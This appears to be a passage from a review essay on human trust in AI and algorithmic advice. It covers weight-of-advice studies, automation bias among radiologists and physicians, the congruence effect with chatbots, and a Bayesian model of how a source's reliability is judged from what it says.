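|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| Equal of the AI | 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Expert | 5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

A weight of 0.4 is realistic. In the forecasting experiment from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI assistant and 0.44 to a human expert. (Fitting a single weight to the rounds with the assistant gave a higher figure of 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.70.) A novice in the table who gives the AI a weight of 0.4 is using half the best weight and misses about a third of the possible improvement. For the expert, 0.4 is twice the best weight, and the final estimate is no better than the expert's own. Any weight more than twice the best one gives a worse result than ignoring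 the advice.

Data from Yaniv's first study can be used to compare, roughly, the weights students gave advice with the best weights under the formula. The estimates in the advice pool were wrong by an average of 49.6 years. The first estimates of the more knowledgeable students were wrong by an average of 46.3 years, and those of the others by 66.0. If these averages can stand in for typical errors, the best weight for the advice was about 0.47 for the more knowledgeable students and 0.64 for the others, but they gave it 0.20 and 0.33. The more knowledgeable students were right to give the advice less weight than the others did, but both groups gave it only about half the best weight.

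Giving the advice too little weight made the students only slightly less accurate, because taking some account of it had already produced most of the benefit. Yaniv used the correct dates to calculate the best weight, which averaged 0.44 across all the students, 0.17 more than they gave. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the average final error from 38.9 years to 37.8 in the more knowledgeable half and from 50.7 to 48.1 in the other.

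The formula also assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the person's, which is doubtful when an AI has learned from the same textbooks as the expert. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the expert in the table to give the AI falls from 0.2 to zero, because the AI's estimate then amounts to the expert's own with extra noise. The best weight for the novice rises from 0.8 to 1, because the novice's estimate amounts to the AI's with extra noise. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for experts to discount an AI and for novices to follow it.

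The formula also leaves out advisers who mislead on purpose. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that people who discount advice in the laboratory may be applying a habit that helps them elsewhere, where trusting too easily can do serious harm. This is a reason for caution about calling the habit irrational, though it doesn't make the students' answers more accurate.

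### Experts who ignored good advice

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, gave people a rule that was more accurate than their own judgment. Participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball, then chose which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years, using the players' batting records and their teams' final positions. The researchers told them that always picking the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. Participants who did badly on the quiz used this rule more and outperformed those who did well. The more knowledgeable participants were nevertheless more confident in their choices.

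They did know baseball, but ignoring the rule made sense only if they could be right more than 75% of the time without it. Overconfidence is an obvious explanation, but the experiment shows only a correlation. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tried to establish whether overconfidence was the cause by changing people's confidence. Participants used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide, and they could look up the prediction of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. In all three experiments, participants seldom looked it up, did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident.

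In the first two experiments, feedback did not reduce participants' overconfidence. In the third, stronger feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy did reduce it, and participants then relied on the equation more and made better judgments. This is good evidence that overconfidence can make people neglect a useful aid. It is less direct evidence about professionals, because the participants in at least the first experiment were psychology students. Professionals do neglect such aids, though. Sieck and Arkes cite a formula for detecting a type of heart disease that physicians in one emergency room used for 2.8% of patients once it became optional.

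Results like these encouraged the belief that people show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm that they would take from a person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite among lay people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. When participants predicted the chart positions of songs, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.21. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of another of these experiments, on romantic attraction, and on average the researchers wrongly expected aversion.

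People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still give it far too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some of 671 participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people, and told the others that the advice came from one of those people. The best weight is close to 1 for the algorithm and about 0.5 for the single person. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

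Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people with 70 American national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events:

- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016
- a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year
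- Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017

Lay people and professionals made forecasts, saw advice attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and then answered again. The lay people gave more weight to the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, and the two groups differed significantly in how they reacted to the two sources (p = .025). The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice was attributed to the algorithm, and about as accurate when it was attributed to people.

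The professionals may have been overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and finds them overwhelmingly overconfident, though two minutes of training helped significantly. But Logg and colleagues did not test forecasting skill when they selected the professionals, who reported making forecasts at work only somewhat more often than the lay people did (3.7 compared with 2.3 on a seven-point scale). The professionals were also older, and 67 of the 70 were men. The comparison of accuracy depends on three events, and the advice was poor for one of them, because it put the probability of the sanctions at 12% and they happened. The experiment is stronger evidence that these professionals took little advice than that their expertise was the reason.

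The professionals' discounting of algorithmic advice is weak evidence that experts distrust AI, because they discounted advice from people too. They differed from the lay participants in not giving algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students likewise discounted advice from other students. So far as these experiments show, experts accept less advice of any kind.

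### Experts who followed bad advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast scans. Each scan came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The figures on their experience come from the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging.

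| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation despite available signs that it is wrong, in this case signs in the scan itself. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, the least experienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings. This suggests that some of them deferred because they were unsure.

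When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. Unlike the baseball experts, the most experienced radiologists therefore do not seem to have lost accuracy by resisting good advice, although they may have reached many of the correct ratings without help.

The gap between the two columns overstates the harm, because it combines the damage from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The most experienced group also had only five radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. In a hospital, users might soon stop trusting a system that was wrong on 12 scans out of 40, but they might keep trusting one that was seldom wrong, and so be less prepared for its errors.

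Experts may also fail to use their knowledge because they do not look closely enough. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. In these cases, readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

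Other clinicians show a similar pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check.

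### Telling good judgment from overconfidence and deference

Whether an expert is sensible to keep rejecting an AI's answers depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two diagnoses. Alone, the doctor is right in 90% of cases and the AI in 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, made up of 18% where the doctor is right and 8% where the AI is right. A doctor with no further information about a case should therefore stick to their own diagnosis every time, even though this would look like complete disregard for the AI.

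Now suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases. The doctor and the AI will disagree in 14%, with the AI right in 9.5% and the doctor in 4.5%. A doctor who still stuck to their own answer would make more wrong diagnoses than one who deferred to the AI, and if they did so because they overestimated their accuracy, that would be overconfidence. Doctors who were skilled enough to justify ignoring an older system may need to reconsider when a more accurate one replaces it.

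A doctor who is right in 90% of cases on average may still be guessing about a rare disease. It is then reasonable to defer to an AI that is right 80% of the time, although the doctor will follow it into error in the other 20%. Those errors show automation bias only if the doctor followed the AI despite a usable sign that it was wrong, such as a test result that did not fit. An expert can sensibly ignore an AI on familiar cases and defer to it on unfamiliar ones, and a single score for how much the expert relies on AI can hide this difference.

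Sorting real cases this way requires knowing how accurate the expert and the AI each are alone, and how confident the expert was in each case. Yaniv had both accuracy measures. The percentages from Dratsch and colleagues do not show how often the same radiologists would have been right without help, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the deference was reasonable.

### Physicians using language models

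Trials of language models, which give physicians a written diagnosis and often the reasons for it, have found that physicians sometimes ignore the advice and sometimes defer to it too much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

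The physicians with access to the model clearly gained little of what it could have offered. They may have been too sure of their own diagnoses, as the baseball experts were of their choices. But they may also have asked the model poor questions or left out relevant facts, and the scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which a model brought a modest improvement, and recent work suggesting that training in using AI increases the benefit. If training helps, some of the physicians' apparent neglect of the model may have come from a lack of skill in using it.

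Physicians also accept wrong answers from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. This is consistent with the 2024 trial, because physicians' average score across cases can stay about the same if they ignore some correct answers and adopt some wrong ones.

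There is less evidence on whether seniority protects physicians against a language model's mistakes. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) tested 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians with and without a model's help. The benefit of that help did not differ significantly with seniority (p = .10), but the researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and it included no junior physicians.

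Physicians may behave differently in a clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments in real consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which the paper takes as strong evidence against direct copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions that the physicians would have reached anyway. The result does not show how physicians would respond to a plausible but wrong answer.

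### From numbers to written text

Yaniv's explanation of egocentric discounting gives a reason to expect that people will discount written text less. His students saw only a date, whereas a chatbot can explain why the canal could not have opened before a certain year, so the reader can inspect the adviser's reasons as well as their own. Experts can also test those reasons, as some participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues seem to have done, and this should make their discounting more selective.

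Weight of advice is also harder to define when the advice is a text rather than a number. A physician may adopt two of an AI's suggested tests, reject its preferred diagnosis and remember a rare disease it mentioned in passing, and no single number describes that response. Even when the advice is a number, weight of advice misses some of its influence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* finds that when a good adviser largely agrees with a person, the advice hardly changes the person's estimate but makes them significantly more confident in it. An expert who appears to have ignored an AI's text may have become more confident in a mistaken view.

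The weights measured in experiments on dates and forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how far an expert will believe a chatbot's answer. The general tendencies for knowledgeable people to accept less advice and for unsure people to defer are more likely to carry over, but it is still unclear how the chatbot's writing changes them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that explanations could help physicians check a diagnosis, but that research on physicians and language models has mostly neglected their effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by contrast, suggests that fluent, assured language may make automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. For medical AI systems generally, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving clinicians visual or written reasons for a recommendation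 does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations.

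## Trusting an AI more when it agrees

In the congruence effect, readers trust a text more, or accept it more readily, because it agrees with what they already believe. For example, a radiologist who thinks a shadow on a scan is harmless may accept an AI system's "benign" at a glance but look again if the answer is "suspicious", even though the system may be equally reliable in both cases. Health Education England's guidance on clinical reasoning and decision making, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, divides the effect into confirmation bias, which is accepting AI information uncritically when it matches the clinician's intuition, and rejection bias, which is dismissing it without due consideration when it does not. Unlike "congruence effect", both names imply that the clinician is at fault.

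People with automation bias follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong, whereas people who show the congruence effect follow it less when it contradicts them. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart only when the person and the machine disagree. If a doctor and an AI make the same mistake, the doctor will probably accept the AI's answer whether the doctor has automation bias or shows the congruence effect.

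People also seek information that fits their existing beliefs, which is what Du (2025) means by "confirmation bias" in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*. For example, someone who suspects that seed oils are unhealthy might ask a chatbot why they are so bad for people, a question that invites agreement. The congruence effect concerns how much that person then trusts the answer. Most experimenters separate trust from the search for agreement by showing participants an answer they did not ask for.

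### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied a form of the effect that they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person being judged. Their three Dutch experiments measured acceptance of the advice. In the first, 605 citizens imagined sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. About half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between following the scores and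 following the evaluations.

Most participants followed the written evaluation. Only 11.5% of those given an algorithm's scores dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those given consultants' scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, meaning that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to human experts. The radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues often followed wrong suggestions, but they had to find the conflicting evidence in a scan, whereas the school board could read it in the written evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that the best evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people are used to reliable machines.

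The second and third experiments added a stereotype. The lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background, who often face negative stereotypes. The analysis covered 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants, all of Dutch descent. The table shows how many of them dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
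|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, March 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, March 2020 | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

With both sources combined, 12.3% of the citizens dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% dismissed the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted this direction and used a one-sided test, which gave p = .042; the more usual two-sided test gives p = .083. They conclude that people adhere selectively to both human and algorithmic advice, and they found no significant difference between the two (p = .147). But nearly all of the gap came from participants who had the consultants' scores. Among those who had the algorithm's scores, the gap was one percentage point, so the experiment is weak evidence that people adhere selectively to AI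 advice.

Another weakness of the design is that the name El Amrani always appeared beside the lowest score. Participants who dismissed that teacher may have found the score more convincing because it fit a stereotype, or they may have been prejudiced against the teacher and ignored the score. Another group that saw the same names and evaluations without scores would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers randomly assigned the surname, which determined whether the advice fit the stereotype, but they assumed that participants of Dutch descent were likely to hold the stereotype.

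The civil servants showed the reverse pattern. They dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often than the Dutch one (5.0% and 8.3%, p = .020), and they followed the algorithm less often than the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the experiment. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

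Civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants (6.9% and 8.8%, p = .431). This supports the researchers' explanation for the wariness of algorithms, but it does little to explain the treatment of the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair, since they answered through a panel linked to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this possible but think a sincere reaction to the scandal is more likely. The third experiment differed from the second in both its participants and its timing, so comparing the two cannot show which explanation is right.

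### Police officers, psychologists and pathologists

A professional's prior belief may come from training instead of prejudice. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three written scenarios in which suspects were fleeing a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. Officers chose which of two places to go to to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place would seem right to someone with police experience. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by highway in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason.

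The main outcome was trust, which officers rated on five seven-point items. The table shows the averages over 294 completed scenarios.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the unexpected place | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| AI recommended the expected place | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted expected recommendations more than unexpected ones, by an estimated 0.38 points (p = .003), or about a third of a standard deviation. Unexpected recommendations still scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Some of the gap may reflect general trust in technology, which was highest among officers who got an expected recommendation without an explanation. However, the researchers suggest that getting advice they agreed with may itself have raised these officers'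 general trust.

Explanations made no significant difference to trust (p = .328). The explanation for the highway was that robbers often flee that way, and the one for the alternative was that blocking it would keep the suspects out of the neighbouring town. Selten and colleagues infer that prior knowledge matters far more than explanations, but their data don't settle this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from a small decrease in trust to an increase of 0.40 points, which is about as large as the effect of agreement. Explanations helped more where the AI contradicted the officers than where it agreed with them, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .42).

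The evidence on acceptance is weaker. Each additional point of trust multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 1.28 (p = .045). But the researchers did not assign officers' levels of trust, and an officer who already favoured the highway would tend both to trust an AI that recommended it and to go there. The researchers also left out of the analysis a group of officers who chose without any recommendation, whose choices could have shown how many would have gone to each place anyway.

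The expected recommendations in this experiment matched what other officers had described in interviews, so an individual participant might still have disagreed with them. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) instead compared a mock AI's recommendations with each participant's own first diagnosis. Mental health professionals and psychology students considered how to assess and prioritise patients, and they were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that matched their diagnosis. Different participants saw different versions of the task, and the paper says that agreement increased trust, which fits a design in which the experimenters assigned agreement.

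Participants who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical when the AI's judgment differed from theirs. This finding concerns how expert people felt, which may not match how expert they were. Bashkirova and Krpan suggest that such scepticism may help practitioners catch a faulty AI's mistakes, but may also mean that an AI built to counteract their biases has little effect on them.

Agreement can also hide an error that the person and the AI share. In *When two wrongs don't make a right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with advice from an AI. They followed the advice more closely when it matched a flawed human judgment. The study measured acceptance of the advice and found an association, which time pressure appeared to weaken. A second opinion is a useful check only if it would often have differed from the first, and an AI that has learned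 from pathologists' own assessments may repeat their errors.

### Written answers from AI

Unlike a recommendation about where to send a patrol car, a written answer gives readers arguments to judge, and they may trust those arguments less when the conclusion surprises them. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) gave 1,502 American adults advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. In two of the scenarios, on eating eggs with high cholesterol and on chest pain, the advice either matched what most people expect or was unexpected but medically accurate. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, expected advice scored 3.46 out of 5 for credibility and unexpected advice 3.12, a gap about the same as that between the nurse (3.53) and ChatGPT (3.21). The experimenters assigned the type of advice and measured trust,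 but as in the police experiment, they relied on what people in general expect.

With political questions, researchers can match answers more closely to each participant's own views. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) describes an experiment with 66 Americans, 35 liberal and 31 conservative. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to answer questions on divisive topics, including abortion, gun laws and immigration, as a liberal Democrat, a moderate independent or a conservative Republican, with or without citations. Each participant saw six screenshots of these answers, one for each combination of political position and citation use. Participants rated two kinds of trust on seven-point scales: performance trust (whether the chatbot is reliable and competent) and moral trust (whether it is ethical, honest and well-meaning).

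| | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the opposing side | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Moderate answer | +0.56 | +0.85 |
| Answer from the participant's own side | +0.55 | +0.97 |

The first row gives the estimated score when a participant with an average tendency to trust chatbots reads an answer without citations. The other rows give the differences from that score. Agreement affected both moral trust and performance trust, but it affected moral trust more. A conservative who read a liberal answer on gun laws therefore tended to doubt the chatbot's competence as well as its values. The researchers suggest that people cannot easily separate competence from values when the question is about values.

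Comparing the two partisan sides works well because the same kind of answer agreed with one group of participants and contradicted the other, so a difference in quality between liberal and conservative answers would largely cancel out. The experimenters also assigned topics and versions at random, so they controlled who saw an agreeable answer. However, they inferred agreement from each person's general politics, so a liberal who opposes stricter gun laws would count as contradicted by a conservative answer they agreed with.

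Participants trusted moderate answers about as much as answers from their own side. Disagreement may lower trust more than agreement raises it, or readers may have found something to agree with in an answer that covered both positions. The moderate answers may also have been better. The same partisan answers agreed with some participants and disagreed with others, so their quality cancels out when comparing agreement with disagreement, but the moderate answers were moderate for everyone, so their quality could have affected the result. The finding gives some hope for chatbots that do not take sides, but the experiment did not examine whether the answers were accurate.

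Citations made no significant difference to either form of trust, whether or not the answer agreed with the participant. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), however, found that citations increased trust. In that study, 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions. Links may reassure readers who have no opinion on the answer, while readers who think an answer about abortion is wrong may distrust its sources too. But the political experiment had only 66 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

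Agreement seems to affect what people do with an AI as well as how they rate it. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments on politically slanted text and images, with 513 participants. People who saw the AI's content as aligned with their own politics accepted it and relied on it more, and were more willing to give the AI access to sensitive parts of their smartphone. Even where the researchers assigned the slant, they only observed perceived alignment, so people who already liked the AI may have been readier to see its politics as their own.

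### Why disagreement can move people more

A reader can trust an agreeable answer more and still change their mind less after reading it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* measured how much AI responses influenced 304 Americans, who each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, read an AI response and then rated their belief again. For the opinions, the experimenters had the AI support the participant's side half the time and oppose it half the time. For the factual claims, the AI was always correct, so it agreed with participants only when they had been right, which was 63% of the time.

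Participants moved about 25 points less toward the AI when they thought it agreed with them than when they thought it disagreed (p < .001). This does not contradict the congruence effect, because much of the gap comes from the scale. Someone at 80 out of 100 can move at most 20 points toward an AI that agrees, but as many as 80 toward one that disagrees. People also have little reason to change sides when the AI already agrees with them. Opposing answers did move people, and on the opinions, the share of participants on the AI's side rose from 50% before its response to 65% after it.

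Separately, participants with stronger prior conviction, meaning those who began further from the middle of the scale, moved less toward the AI, changed sides less often and felt less influenced by it (p < .001 for each). Conviction may only be a proxy for something else, such as having thought about the issue before.

The analysis used perceived agreement because participants sometimes misread the AI. They misjudged which side it was on in 9.8% of trials, somewhat more often when they started out unsure. They moved away from the AI's actual position in 75% of the trials where they misjudged its side, compared with 13% of the other trials. Some apparent resistance to the AI was therefore probably misunderstanding. Perceived agreement was also observed, not assigned, even for the opinions, because participants judged it after reading the response.

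*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) also found that AI influenced people who disagreed with it. Participants talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, and their opinions moved toward the model's slant regardless of their own politics.

### Bias or good sense

Suppose an AI predicts that cash machine robbers are heading for a quiet street in town. It may have information that a police officer with twenty years' experience lacks, but the officer has seen many robbers take the highway. The officer can therefore reasonably suspect an error more than a new recruit would, and trust the prediction less. An officer with a mistaken hunch about robbers would also trust it less. Both officers would show the congruence effect, and their trust ratings would look the same.

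Most of these experiments had no correct answer that could be used to tell the two officers apart. The police scenarios were fictional, so there was no true answer to where the suspects fled, and people don't agree on whether gun laws should be stricter. Even when there is a correct answer, it is not enough to tell the officers apart. The unexpected health advice was accurate, so readers who doubted it were wrong, but they may have seen a lot of surprising health advice that was false. Doubting such advice could be a sensible policy that failed in this case.

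Selective adherence raises a different concern because it can be discriminatory. If two teachers have the same score and written evaluation, dismissing one more readily because of a Moroccan surname is discrimination, whatever the participant believes about the score's reliability.

To judge whether someone trusts an agreeing AI too much, researchers need to know how accurate the person and the AI are and how much their errors overlap. They need the same information to judge whether an expert discounts advice too much. Agreement is weak evidence that the AI is reliable if, for example, the chatbot has adapted its answer to the user's stated opinion. Researchers could use Bayesian models of source reliability to calculate how much trust should rise or fall, then compare the result with people's ratings. They would need a further measure to detect motivated reasoning, because a person who wants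 a conclusion to be true and one who merely thinks it likely can give an agreeing answer the same high rating.

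## Judging a source by what it says: the Bayesian account

Someone in Rome who installs a new weather app in July and reads that it will snow tomorrow will probably doubt the app as well as the forecast. This is an example of the congruence effect, but few people would call it a bias.

Sperber and other cognitive scientists call people's defences against misinformation epistemic vigilance. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) distinguishes vigilance toward the source (whom to believe) from vigilance toward the content (what to believe). A good source must be both competent and willing to share what it knows. Even two-year-olds check content, often trying to correct statements they believe are false. The two kinds of vigilance can work together, as with the weather app, where an implausible forecast is also a reason to doubt its source.

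A safer way to judge a source is to compare its past claims with what turned out to be true, as manufacturers do with pregnancy tests. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this an outcome-based strategy. Readers of AI text seldom learn the outcome, so they often have to use a belief-based strategy, which compares the claim with what they currently believe. The two strategies are not sharply distinct, because people also have to use what they know to interpret outcomes.

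### The model

Two philosophers, Bovens and Hartmann, put the belief-based strategy into mathematical form in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, a source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its reports have nothing to do with the truth. The reader doesn't know which. Three numbers describe the situation when the source asserts some claim H:

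- p is the probability that the reader gave to H beforehand.
- r is the probability that the reader gave to the source being reliable. In this model, r is the reader's trust.
- a is the probability that an unreliable source would assert H, whether or not H is true.

An unreliable source with a = 0.5 is like someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The model also assumes that the source's reliability and the truth of H are independent before the source says anything.

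The reader could have come to hear H in three ways:

- The source is reliable and H is true, with probability rp.
- The source is unreliable, H is true, and the source asserts it anyway, with probability (1 − r)pa.
- The source is unreliable, H is false, and the source asserts it anyway, with probability (1 − r)(1 − p)a.

Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, the total is rp + (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives each possibility its share of this total. The source is reliable only in the first case, so

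P(reliable | says H) = rp / (rp + (1 − r)a)

H is true in the first two cases, so

P(H | says H) = p(r + (1 − r)a) / (rp + (1 − r)a)

### A believer and a doubter

Suppose the woman who opposes the nuclear power station and an engineer who works there both ask an unfamiliar chatbot whether nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity. The chatbot says yes. Before asking, both thought it was 60% likely to be reliable (r = 0.6) and that, if unreliable, it would have a 50% chance of saying yes (a = 0.5). The engineer had given the claim a probability of 0.9, and the woman had given it 0.1.

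In 1,000 such situations, the woman would expect the chatbot to be reliable in 600 and to say yes in the 60 of those where nuclear power really is safer. In the other 400, she would expect it to toss a coin and say yes 200 times, with nuclear power safer in 20 of those cases. Of the 260 yeses, 60 would come from a reliable chatbot (23%) and 80 would be true (31%). The engineer would expect 740 yeses, of which 540 would come from a reliable chatbot (73%) and 720 would be true (97%).

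| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the answer | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Trust before the answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Trust after the answer | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Belief after the answer | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Later belief in a second claim, first held at 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The doubter ends up trusting the chatbot less than the believer does, yet moves 21 percentage points while the believer moves 7. The reason is clearer in odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The answer multiplies anybody's odds by (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a), which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 here and does not depend on p. The doubter's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 and the believer's from 9:1 to 36:1. Both take the answer as equally strong evidence, but the believer was already nearly certain. Someone with a strong view can therefore distrust an AI's answer and still move toward it without contradiction.

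The woman would make a mistake if she lowered her trust to 0.23 and then used that figure to weigh the same answer. She would be counting the improbability of the claim twice, and her belief in it would end up at 0.15 instead of 0.31.

Her lower trust does affect how much she believes the next claim. Suppose the chatbot says that Brazil is larger than Australia, and both people had been undecided about that. With p and a both at 0.5, each person's new belief is 0.5 plus half their trust in the chatbot, or about 0.87 for the engineer and 0.62 for the woman. Without the question about nuclear power, both would have gone to 0.80, so they differ about Brazil only because they disagreed about nuclear power.

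### Whether people reason this way

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested these predictions with human sources. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of a source, such as Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, from 0 to 10. They then read a claim from the source and rated him again. Michael, for example, recommended either plenty to drink for a severe cough, which people expect, or valium, which they don't. Expected claims raised reliability ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12.

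When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people from an online labour market, expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.20, a drop that could be due to chance. These claims may not have been surprising enough. A separate group from the same labour market had rated them 4.31 out of 10 for how convincing they were, compared with 2.96 in the earlier sample. In the model, trust falls only when p is below a, so a claim that readers consider almost as likely as not should lower trust only slightly.

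A third experiment, with 416 people, tested for carry-over to a second claim. Participants read a neutral claim, such as one about a new heart medicine, and rated only that claim. They found it 0.64 points more convincing when the same person had earlier said something expected than when the person had said something unexpected. Most of the difference seems to come from distrust after unexpected claims, since expected ones raised the rating by only 0.09 points compared with no earlier claim. Nobody had asked participants about the source's reliability, so they seem to have judged it spontaneously.

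### The argument and its premises

The case for trusting a source less after an improbable claim has four premises:

1. The reader is unsure whether the source is reliable.
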